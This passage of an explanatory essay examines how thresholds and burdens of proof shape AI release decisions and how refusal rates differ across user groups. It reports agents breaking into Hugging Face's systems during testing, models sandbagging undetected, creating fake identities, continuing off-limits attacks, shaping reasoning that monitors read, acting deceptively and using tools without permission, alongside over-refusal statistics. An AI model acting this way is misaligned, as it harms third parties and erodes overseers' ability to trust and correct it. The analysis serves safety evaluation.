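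New York City used the same ratio in Local Law 144, which it has enforced since 2023. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor calculate selection ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and publish a summary. The law sets no minimum, so a tool with a ratio of 0.5 can comply, although the employer may still face a claim under discrimination law. Readers of the summary are left to decide what ratio is too low, and many will probably compare it with 0.8.

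### Why people use conventional cutoffs

Neither 80 percent nor 0.1 percent follows from a calculation of harm, but even a somewhat arbitrary fixed number can be useful. An employer can check its hiring figures before an agency does, and a developer can run AILuminate's practice prompts before the official test. Results are comparable when everyone uses the same mark. When AILuminate launched in December 2024, MLCommons' founder Peter Mattson said that companies had "no standardized way of evaluating product safety" (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Fixing the mark in advance also prevents evaluators from choosing one that suits a favoured system after seeing the results.

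These benefits would be much the same at 0.05 or 0.2 percent, so they cannot justify choosing 0.1 percent. The harm a given rate permits also depends on how people use the system. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a service that receives a million harmful requests a month would give 1,000 violating answers, and a service that receives a thousand would give one. The same mark may be too lenient for the first service and stricter than necessary for the second.

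A well-known cutoff also gives developers a reason to aim for a passing score rather than a safer system. MLCommons tries to prevent this by keeping the official prompts and the judges secret, and it can ban developers who break its rules. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the judges are right.

Under the four-fifths rule, an employer below 80 percent can still defend its method by showing that it is related to the job, so agencies use the cutoff to decide where to look more closely. Many benchmark pass marks lack this advantage, but evaluators could use them in the same way. If a system gave 13 violating responses, they would read all 13 before deciding whether it passed. They might reasonably pass a system that left out 13 disclaimers and fail one that gave a single usable recipe for a weapon.

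## Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release

A company that releases a model acts on the claim that the model is safe, although no amount of testing can make that claim certain. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists face the same problem whenever they accept a hypothesis, and that how strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

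The earlier rule for refusing requests also applies here. If releasing a dangerous model is k times as bad as holding back a safe one, releasing has the lower expected loss only when the probability of danger is below 1/(1 + k). Two people who agree on that probability can therefore disagree about the release if they choose different values of k.

### Leaving the decision to someone else

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it. He pointed out that people use the same hypothesis for different purposes. A physician and a veterinarian may both want to know whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus, but the harm from a mistake would differ between them, so one verdict could not suit them both.

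Likewise, if evaluators estimate a 3 percent chance that a model is dangerous, a company could give it to a few trusted testers, for whom it sets k at 9 (a limit of 10 percent), but not to the public, for whom it sets k at 99 (a limit of 1 percent).

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 3 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3 percent. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of belief amounts to accepting a hypothesis about it, and that disagreement is hard to settle. Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000). She argued that scientists risk harmful errors before they calculate a probability, when they choose a method and decide what to record as evidence. In one of her cases, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats that had eaten dioxin, and disagreed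 about which showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours raises more false alarms about dioxin, while leaving them out misses more real tumours.

Evaluators of AI models make similar decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 156-question test on mistakes in laboratory procedures. GPT-6 Astra scored 48 percent, or 63 percent after an adjustment for refusals. Both scores are above OpenAI's threshold of 36.4 percent, so the adjustment did not change the result, but it would have if the threshold had been 55 percent.

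In another test, ExploitBench, the model had to attack a program through a particular known security flaw. On one task it failed to do so, but it recalled a different flaw and used that to take control of the program. Testers may underestimate the model if they discard this success, but if they count it, they may credit the model with skill when it was relying on memory.

Any probability evaluators report reflects choices like these. Jeffrey's division of labour is still useful, because a company, a regulator and a customer can each apply their own k to a published probability. But they can only do so properly if the evaluators also publish the choices behind that probability.

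### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Many industries compare the probability of harm with a limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such a limit a risk threshold and defines it by the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per year of operation and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

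A single limit on expected harm may not be enough. A 1 in 100 chance of $10 million in damage and a 1 in 100,000 chance of $10 billion in damage both have an expected cost of $100,000. Someone who considers the larger disaster more than 1,000 times as bad, perhaps because a society could not easily recover from it, needs separate limits for different severities. Koessler and colleagues find that separate limits are much more common than a single limit on expected harm.

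AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds instead, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do something specific, such as attack well-protected computers unaided. Testers can measure a capability more easily than a risk, which also depends on who will misuse the model and whether the safeguards will stop them. The EU's AI Act identifies models that need closer attention by an even simpler measure, the amount of computation used in training.

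At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider severe risks intolerable, but left open whether to define those thresholds by risk or capability. Koessler and colleagues doubt that anyone knows whether the capability thresholds companies chose keep risk acceptable. They recommend that companies first choose a risk threshold and then work out which capabilities and safeguards would keep risk below it.

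With invented numbers, the calculation could go like this:

1. The company accepts at most 0.001 additional successful attacks a year because of its model.
2. It expects 20 groups a year to seek the model's help with an attack.
3. Tests suggest that the help would raise each group's chance of success by 1 percentage point.
4. Without safeguards, the model would cause 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 additional attacks a year, which is 200 times the limit.
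5. The safeguards must therefore stop at least 99.5 percent of the groups.

If the model raised each group's chance of success by only 0.005 percentage points, it would stay within the limit without any safeguards, so that increase is the capability threshold that follows from this risk threshold. But if 200 groups sought help instead of 20, the safeguards would have to stop 99.95 percent of them, and nobody knows the number of groups to within a factor of ten. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide releases by themselves. They also warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. A risk threshold is still useful because it makes a company state how much harm it will accept, ideally before it has a finished model to sell.

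### Benefits, costs and uncertainty

According to Koessler and colleagues, anyone who sets a risk threshold must also decide how to weigh a model's harms against its benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to treat uncertainty about these harms, benefits and costs.

A model that finds unknown security flaws helps the people who repair them as well as the people who exploit them. It may be reasonable to accept more risk from such a model than from one that only writes advertisements. But a model may benefit some people and harm others, and a limit based on total benefit ignores this. Some industries do take it into account. US oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits where they put schools, hospitals or prisons at risk.

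Safety measures can be expensive. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its most capable models during training and testing took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running them. Some regulators require companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets companies skip a measure whose cost is out of proportion to its benefit. A fixed limit on risk does not allow this. The victim of an attack might well prefer the fixed limit, because an expensive safeguard would have protected them just as well as a cheap one.

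The decision to release a model can depend on how the company handles uncertainty about the risk. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster. An evaluator thinks the risk is probably 0.5 in 10,000, but gives a 5 percent chance to a more pessimistic theory under which it is 100 in 10,000. The most likely value is within the limit, but the average is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 100, or about 5.5 in 10,000, which is more than five times the limit. A company would therefore release the model if it used the most likely value, but not if it used the average.

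### The burden of proof

The decision to release a model, like AILuminate's limit on violating responses, can depend on whether the developer has to prove the model safe or a critic has to prove it dangerous.

Suppose a company considers a model too dangerous to release if it can complete more than 20 percent of a certain kind of attack. In a test with 60 such attacks, it completes 9, or 15 percent. With so few attacks, the result is compatible with a true rate from about 8 to 25 percent.

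| Rule | What the test shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Release unless the evidence shows a rate above 20% | The rate could be as low as 8% | Release |
| Release only if the evidence shows a rate below 20% | The rate could be as high as 25% | Hold back |

On Rudner's argument, the two rules disagree about how bad it is to release a dangerous model compared with withholding a safe one. If someone considers every rate equally likely before the test, the chance that the true rate is above 20 percent is about 20 percent after it. They should then hold the model back if they think releasing a dangerous model is more than four times as bad as withholding a safe one. A company that holds a model back only when it is at least 95 percent sure of danger is acting as if withholding a safe model were 19 times as bad as releasing a dangerous one, which few people would defend for a model that might help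 to make weapons. A company that tolerates at most a 5 percent chance of danger is acting as if releasing a dangerous model were 19 times as bad as withholding a safe one.

Demanding evidence of safety also has problems, because failing to find a danger is weak evidence that there is none. A model may do badly because the testers failed to draw out its full ability, or because it underperformed on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection when instructed to. In a September revision to the system card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Taken literally, a demand for proof of safety would block every model, including ones that would have helped people protect themselves. Anyone who demands evidence has to specify how much is enough, which again requires a view about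 k.

### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. This is a capability threshold, so it does not specify how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do.

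On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. It based this on preliminary tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent. If it had required evidence that the model was dangerous, it could have carried on as before until the tests were finished.

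The company had also recently learned that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and demanded stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Anthropic did not think it needed to slow down at the time. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it had insisted a few days earlier that its measures were solid enough.

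By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but the security flaws it covers were old enough that the model might have learned about them in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a protected browser and gained full control of a protected operating system.

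OpenAI released the model two days later. The company can still release a model that crosses the threshold if it judges that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and it decided that they did. An internal safety group advises OpenAI's leadership on such decisions, so the developer judged its own model, although outside testers supplied some of the evidence.

Some of that evidence is hard to translate into a level of risk. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safety training, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful cybersecurity requests, a large improvement on the 59 percent refused by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The tests excluded the filters and account checks that surround the model in use, and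 the prompts were unusually difficult, so the real success rate may be much lower. OpenAI does not give an overall probability that an attacker would succeed.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate users' harmless work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI admitted that users would face more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and reserved the most advanced functions for a small group of testers.

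Other reasonable criteria would have given different verdicts:

| Criterion | Result for GPT-6 Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards reduce severe risk sufficiently | Met, in OpenAI's judgement | Release |
| No general release of a model at the Critical level | Critical for cybersecurity | Hold back |
| Fewer attempts than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack the test's security systems | 0% against 56% of OpenAI's tests | Release |
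| Fewer forbidden attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol in British government simulations | 29.2% against 6.3% | Hold back |
| At least as easy to monitor as GPT-5.6 Sol | Harder to monitor | Hold back |

The same two models rank in opposite orders in the third and fourth rows, although both rows seem to measure whether a model will attack something it was not supposed to. OpenAI's test gave models very hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models would insert malicious code into other people's software. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra sometimes created fake identities to do this, and in some runs continued after being told that the targets were off limits.

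Neither result invalidates the other. OpenAI designed its test after the Hugging Face incident, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of misconduct without learning to avoid others. The Institute tested Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards and warned that the model might have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. Someone who relies mainly on monitoring and filters could still defend the release, but anyone who wants the model itself to be trustworthy has good reason to object. The objection is stronger because OpenAI found Astra better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which the monitors read.

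### Thresholds for biological weapons

Astra remained below OpenAI's marks for Critical biological capability. Nobody can safely test whether a model could design a dangerous new pathogen, so OpenAI uses related tasks that are less dangerous. The table gives the best result of the Astra versions it reports:

| Task | Mark | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether altered virus shells will package successfully | 0.600 | 0.528 |
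| Predict how mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Predict which coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predict mutations in evolving plasmids and the viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI based the first mark on guidance from experts inside and outside the company. For the others, it used internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that some were hard to set. It calls the marks indicative and expects to change them. They are expert guesses about where a worrying ability begins, not derived from a level of risk.

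If the mark on the first task had been 0.50, Astra would have crossed it, and so would GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529. A fairly small change in expert opinion could therefore have reversed the result on that task, though this doesn't show that 0.50 would be the better mark. The other results are further from their marks, so it would take a larger change in opinion to reverse them.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic judged its own model. It concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its CB-1 threshold but not its CB-2 threshold. CB-1 concerns significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 concerns help with novel weapons that could cause far greater damage. Both thresholds depend on how much help counts as significant.

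If Anthropic was wrong about CB-1, it has imposed safeguards the model did not need, and some biologists will get unnecessary refusals. An error about CB-2 would mean that it has released a model with safeguards designed for a smaller danger. An evaluator who demanded evidence of safety could accept the CB-1 finding without further argument, but would want to know whether Anthropic had shown that the model fell short of CB-2 or had only found no convincing sign that the model had reached it. An evaluator who used a risk threshold might reach a different conclusion, since a small chance of helping with a novel weapon could contribute more expected harm than a large chance of helping with a known one.

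### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. This time the criterion was the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes used outside tools without asking permission.

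Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved on another measure, avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. If OpenAI had judged the model by how many tasks it finished, the same tests might have supported releasing it.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its scope and letting it push through obstacles. An agent can stop when it was allowed to continue, or continue when it should have stopped, much as a chatbot can refuse too often or too rarely. Suppose that in 1,000 tasks the older model gives up too early 80 times and exceeds its authority 5 times, while the newer one gives up too early 30 times and exceeds its authority 12 times. The newer model leaves 50 fewer tasks unfinished but commits 7 more violations. It is better only for someone who considers a violation less bad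 than about 7 unfinished tasks. That may be reasonable if the violation is opening the wrong file, but hardly if it is breaking into a hospital's computers.

These numbers are invented. Press reports of the decision give neither the real error rates nor the threshold the model failed to meet, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI applied a fixed limit or required the new model to be no worse than the old one. The second would be a relative standard, and GPT-6 Astra had itself done badly in the British simulations.

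According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will look for the cause of the problems, use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, and keep the same base model for later versions. This approach is sensible, but a later version could pass because OpenAI trained it on situations like those in the tests. A pass would therefore be convincing only on tests that played no part in the training.

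### Standards that depend on competitors

A company's standard may also depend on what other companies do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the overall risk had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to find that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

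Anthropic once promised to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards, though it reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. It dropped the promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for such clauses is that a company should count only the risk it adds. Suppose a competitor's model already creates a 10 in 10,000 chance of a disaster, and a second company's model would add 1 in 10,000. Holding back would reduce the total only from 11 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000. The second company might also lose customers to the less careful developer, and with them its influence over how others build AI.

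But every company can use the same argument. If five companies each add a risk of 1 in 10,000, the total rises from 10 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000, even though none of them exceeds a limit of 2 in 10,000 on the risk it adds. Companies also have an incentive to judge a competitor's safeguards as poor. OpenAI's conditions reduce this problem because the company has to announce the adjustment and remain more careful than the competitor. But deciding whether an adjustment meaningfully increases the overall risk requires the kind of estimate that Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable.

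Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of AI depends on developers' choices, including whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and so shouldn't be treated as a fixed probability. He proposes legislation with safety thresholds that every company would have to meet before advancing its models further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the proposal would let the government block unsafe models, and that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Critics quoted there want a ban on AI too powerful to control, because they don't believe any such threshold would be safe enough.

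In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi makes a related criticism of Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier and encouraging others to copy its safety practices. Thezvi argues that competing also encourages others to go faster, and that the practices they copy may still be far from adequate. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, also proposes shared safety standards. A standard binding on everyone would remove much of the case for competitor clauses, since a company that met it would no longer be at a disadvantage to one that did not. It would have to cover every developer able to build a comparable model, including those abroad.

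### The EU code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, comes closest to a common procedure for accepting risk. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must define measurable levels of each severe risk in advance, based at least on what a model can do. They must also explain how they will use these levels to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take further measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model.

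The code also requires a safety margin that allows for errors in the tests, future improvements in the model and the possible failure of safeguards. This puts part of the burden of proof on the developer, because a result just below a limit may not be enough. But companies propose their own limits and margins. In the example of the 60 attacks, where the limit was 20 percent and the model completed 15 percent, a company could release the model with a margin of 3 percentage points but not with a margin of 10.

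## Comparing error rates across groups of users

A model can meet every limit on its overall error rates and still refuse some groups of users far more often than others. The fairness theorem applies in its original form to any check for this disparity, with harmful requests in place of new arrests.

### A filter and two groups

Suppose a company puts a filter in front of its model, and two groups of users send 100,000 requests each. Five percent of the requests from group A are harmful, compared with 1 percent from group B. In each group, the filter misses 10 percent of the harmful requests, and half of the requests it blocks are harmful.

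| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 4,500 | 900 |
| Harmless requests | 95,000 | 99,000 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 4,500 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 4.7% | 0.9% |

The filter is 5.2 times as likely to refuse a harmless request from group A. Given the base rates, the miss rate and the predictive value, Chouldechova's identity allows no other false positive rates. A company that wants to equalise them has to let something else differ:

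| Change | Predictive value, A and B | Miss rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower A's false positive rate to 0.9%, keep the miss rates | 84% and 50% | 10% and 10% |
| Raise B's false positive rate to 4.7%, keep the miss rates | 50% and 16% | 10% and 10% |
| Lower A's false positive rate to 0.9%, keep the predictive values | 50% and 50% | 83% and 10% |

The first change would be welcome, but the company would need a filter that better distinguishes group A's harmful requests from its harmless ones. Moving a threshold would not be enough. The second change blocks about 3,800 more harmless requests from group B without blocking any more harmful ones. The third lets through about 3,600 more harmful requests from group A.

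Chouldechova also showed that when a flag brings a heavier penalty, the average penalty for innocent people differs between groups by the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If each user sent one request and the company suspended the account for 30 days after a block, innocent users in group A would lose an average of 1.4 days of access, and those in group B would lose 0.3 days.

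Equal predictive values matter more in this case because the company would want a block to be equally strong evidence against an account in either group. If a block only stops one request and nobody reviews it afterwards, that reason mostly no longer applies, and the harmless users in group A have the stronger complaint.

The shares of harmful requests, 5 and 1 percent, also depend on contested labels. Suppose that 2,000 of group A's 5,000 harmful requests are dual-use questions about computer security, which a second evaluator would label harmless, and that the filter blocks 90 percent of them. By the second evaluator's labels, group A has a base rate of 3 percent, a false positive rate of 6.5 percent and a predictive value of 30 percent. The filter no longer meets even the criterion of equal predictive values, although it has blocked the same requests.

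### The same request from different users

If the two groups word their requests alike and the filter uses only the wording, its error rates will be the same in both groups. With a miss rate of 10 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent, 70 percent of the blocks in group A would be correct, but only 31 percent of those in group B. To make these predictive values match, the company would have to include each user's group in the filter's input.

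Suppose a certain wording is ten times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones. A request with that wording has a 34 percent chance of being harmful if it comes from group A, and a 9 percent chance if it comes from group B. A filter that took the group into account and blocked anything above 20 percent would refuse a user from group A and answer a user from group B who typed the same words. Both probabilities are correct, but if the groups were ethnic, most people would call this discrimination.

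Evaluators can test whether a model treats groups differently by sending it the same request several times and changing only what indicates the user's group. The correct label should normally stay the same across these versions, so a difference in base rates can't justify a difference in refusals. Many of the differences researchers have found this way are defects that a developer could fix without having to trade one fairness metric against another.

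### Dialect and stated identity

In the best-known early example, Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that offensive-language classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The labels were part of the problem, since annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them about its dialect. An evaluator using the original labels would have counted many of the classifiers' mistakes as correct.

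Later studies tested whether language models refuse some users more than others. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They used the same questions for every biography, so base rates did not affect the comparison.

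Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11 percent of the time when the biography described a foreign user with little education and poor English, and 3.6 percent of the time without a biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B did not refuse this user more often than they refused when given no biography. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 44 percent of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1 percent for highly educated users. They acknowledge that the generated biographies were caricatures, which may exaggerate the effect.

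In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, each after an introduction from an invented user. GPT-3.5 refused 76 percent of requests for a conservative position when the user was liberal and 44 percent when the user was conservative. For liberal positions, it refused liberal users 40 percent of the time and conservative users 68 percent. These rates are high partly because the researchers kept only requests that the model had refused for some users and answered for others.

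GPT-3.5 refused requests for illegal or censored information more often when they came from women, younger people and Asian Americans. This result is less secure, because Li and colleagues also found significantly different refusal rates for these requests between two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group. Each group had only five introductions, so incidental details in them may explain some of the gaps between groups. The difference by age may not be a defect, because a developer could reasonably want a model to be more careful with a 14-year-old.

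In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) separated what users say about themselves from how they write. They asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete about 2,200 harmless sentences from BOLD. Some requests began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others had no such statement, but their instruction was in African American English or Singlish (informal Singaporean English).

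Qwen never refused. With Gemma, stating that the user was Black rather than white raised the probability of refusal by 7.5 percentage points. Haq and Saldías also conclude that dialect works as a "jailbreak" that reduces refusals to nearly zero, but their counts don't support this for African American English:

| Request to Gemma | Soft refusals |
|---|---|
| Standard English, no biography | 95 (4%) |
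| African American English, no biography | 116 (5%) |
| Singlish, no biography | 16 (1%) |
| Standard English, Black user | 630 (29%) |
| Standard English, white or Singaporean user | 848 for both together (19%) |

Any biography made Gemma refuse far more often, and the requests in dialect had none. Compared with standard English requests that also had no biography, African American English led to slightly more refusals, and only Singlish led to fewer.

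These refusals also probably had little to do with safety. Of 1,743 refusals, 98 percent were "soft", a category that includes replies asking for the full prompt. The BOLD prompts are unfinished sentences, so Gemma may often have failed to recognise the task. A Black user would still have got worse service, but loosening the safety training might not fix that.

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, argue that researchers have overestimated the effect of identity. They asked 16 open-weight models how a member of a certain group would classify a text, for example by how offensive it was. Refusal rates on the offensiveness task ranged from 0 to 87 percent across models. The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the group and the wording of the prompt. Group effects shrank in newer Llama and Qwen models but grew in Gemma 2.

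On average, the models refused most often when the group was Black people (15 percent), followed by white people (12 percent). This suggests that mentioning race at all was a large part of what triggered refusals. The study is weaker evidence about how models treat users, since the group described an imagined judge and not the person asking. It does show that the gap measured on one model is a poor predictor of the gap on another.

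### The group a request mentions

Many of the requests that models wrongly refuse mention a group, regardless of who sends them. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) used templates about social situations, such as renting a room to someone with a mental health condition, and varied the person's nationality. When the prompts asked how the model would feel, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When they asked what action to take, it refused 58 and 33 of 60. Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none.

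Researchers who test models for bias often discard refusals before scoring, which would have removed this difference from the results. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate fairness, also criticises the practice, because refusals determine who can get information. But when Kashif and colleagues included the refusals, the scores became more misleading. One judge model had flagged answers about North Koreans as biased 2.4 times as often as answers about Americans. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 2.0, because the judge usually rated a polite refusal as unbiased. A judge that reads one response at a time cannot detect that one group gets more refusals than another.

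Their count of refusals also depended on how the search handled apostrophes. Llama wrote "I can't assist with that request" with a curly apostrophe in 20 responses about North Koreans, but the original search matched only straight ones. Correcting the search raised the ratio for the second set of prompts from 1.15 to 1.76.

A higher refusal rate is sometimes better for a group. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) asked models for harmful content aimed at different groups and found that refusal rates varied by gender, sexual orientation, nationality and religion. In these tests, a group with fewer refusals gets less protection. Mixing these requests with harmless ones about the same groups could make good protection look like unfair treatment.

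*VISTA* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about pictures. One of them, Qwen2-VL, refused 51 percent of the time for Asian people and 35 percent for Black people. In most of its refusals, it explained that one should not judge people by appearance. That may be the right reply to some questions, but it would not explain the gap between the groups. Four of the six models refused at most 2.2 percent of the time for any group.

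### Refusals in different languages

In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) gave two models 4,900 unfinished sentences about social groups in English and the same sentences in Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none in either language. Swahili speakers found systematic errors in the machine-translated prompts, so the two versions were not always equivalent.

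Of the 169 refusals, 104 were for sentences about race or ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues give the refusal rate for "Black person" as 17.8 percent, but a term used in 50 templates can't have that rate. Thirty refusals would be 17.8 percent of the 169, so GPT-5.2 probably refused 30 of the 50 sentences, or 60 percent.

They count all of these refusals as false because the sentences are neutral. Some evaluators would disagree, since one of the templates, "A [group] tends to...", invites a generalisation, and the judge model found stereotypes in 43 percent of GPT-5.2's English completions. If refusing such requests were labelled correct, the English users would have received a safer model than the Swahili users.

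The refusals also affect the paper's other results. GPT-5.2's rate of stereotypes about race was 39 percent in English and 51 percent in Swahili, a gap of 12 points. The reported test statistic matches a sample of 600 sentences in each language, including the 104 that GPT-5.2 refused in English. If those refusals contained no stereotypes, the rate among answered English sentences was 47 percent, and the gap was 4 points.

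Other studies disagree on which languages get more refusals. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that Llama 2 models refused harmless prompts more often in Japanese and Chinese than in Italian and French. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on rewriting hateful text politely and found many wrong refusals in Spanish and few in Chinese. The tasks and models differed, so a developer would have to test its own model in each language it offers.

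### Adjusting for the mix of prompts

Evaluators who can't send identical requests for every group have to account for differences in the groups' mix of requests. In the two-group example, the filter blocks 9 percent of all requests from group A and 1.8 percent of those from group B, but much of the gap arises because a larger share of group A's requests are harmful.

Al Hasan and Biswas calculate the refusal rate that each group would have with the same mix as the whole test set:

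adjusted rate = refusal rate on the group's toxic prompts × overall toxic share + refusal rate on the group's benign prompts × overall benign share

If the overall harmful share is 3 percent, the adjusted rates are 7.3 percent for group A and 3.6 percent for group B. The gap falls from 7.2 points to 3.7, and the remaining gap comes from the unequal false positive rates.

The adjustment is the product of two differences: the group's toxic share minus the overall toxic share, and the refusal rate on toxic prompts minus the rate on benign ones. On ToxiGen it was never more than 1.16 points, presumably because about half of the prompts for each group are toxic. The paper's text gives 2.16 points for the model Teuken, but the largest value for Teuken in the paper's table is 0.88.

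Al Hasan and Biswas mistakenly label a positive adjustment as over-protection of the group. Under their formula, the adjustment measures only the effect of the mix. A group with an average mix would have an adjustment of zero even if the model refused every harmless prompt about it.

False positive rates don't need this correction because they already exclude harmful requests. The mix of harmful and harmless prompts therefore doesn't affect the audit's finding that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16 percent of harmless prompts about Jewish people. But the prompts about each group are different texts, and some sets may contain more harmless prompts that look harmful. This is the problem of infra-marginality again, and adjusting for the toxic share doesn't remove it. Using a template in which only the group changes comes closer to removing it.

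### Small groups and combinations of groups

The refusal ratio of 2.15 for North Korean prompts has a 95 percent interval from 1.52 to 3.31. This is good evidence of a difference, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The interval would be far wider if Llama rarely refused, because there would be few refusals to count.

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 harmless requests and a model wrongly refuses 2 percent of them. Dividing the requests equally by two genders, five ethnic groups and four languages gives 40 combinations, each with 250 requests and about 5 wrong refusals. For a combination with exactly 5, the 95 percent confidence interval for the wrong-refusal rate runs from about 0.7 to 4.6 percent.

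Even if the model treated all 40 groups alike, there would be a 71 percent chance that at least one showed an error rate of 4 percent or more, twice the true rate. An evaluator would need about 1,140 requests from each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between error rates of 2 percent and 4 percent.

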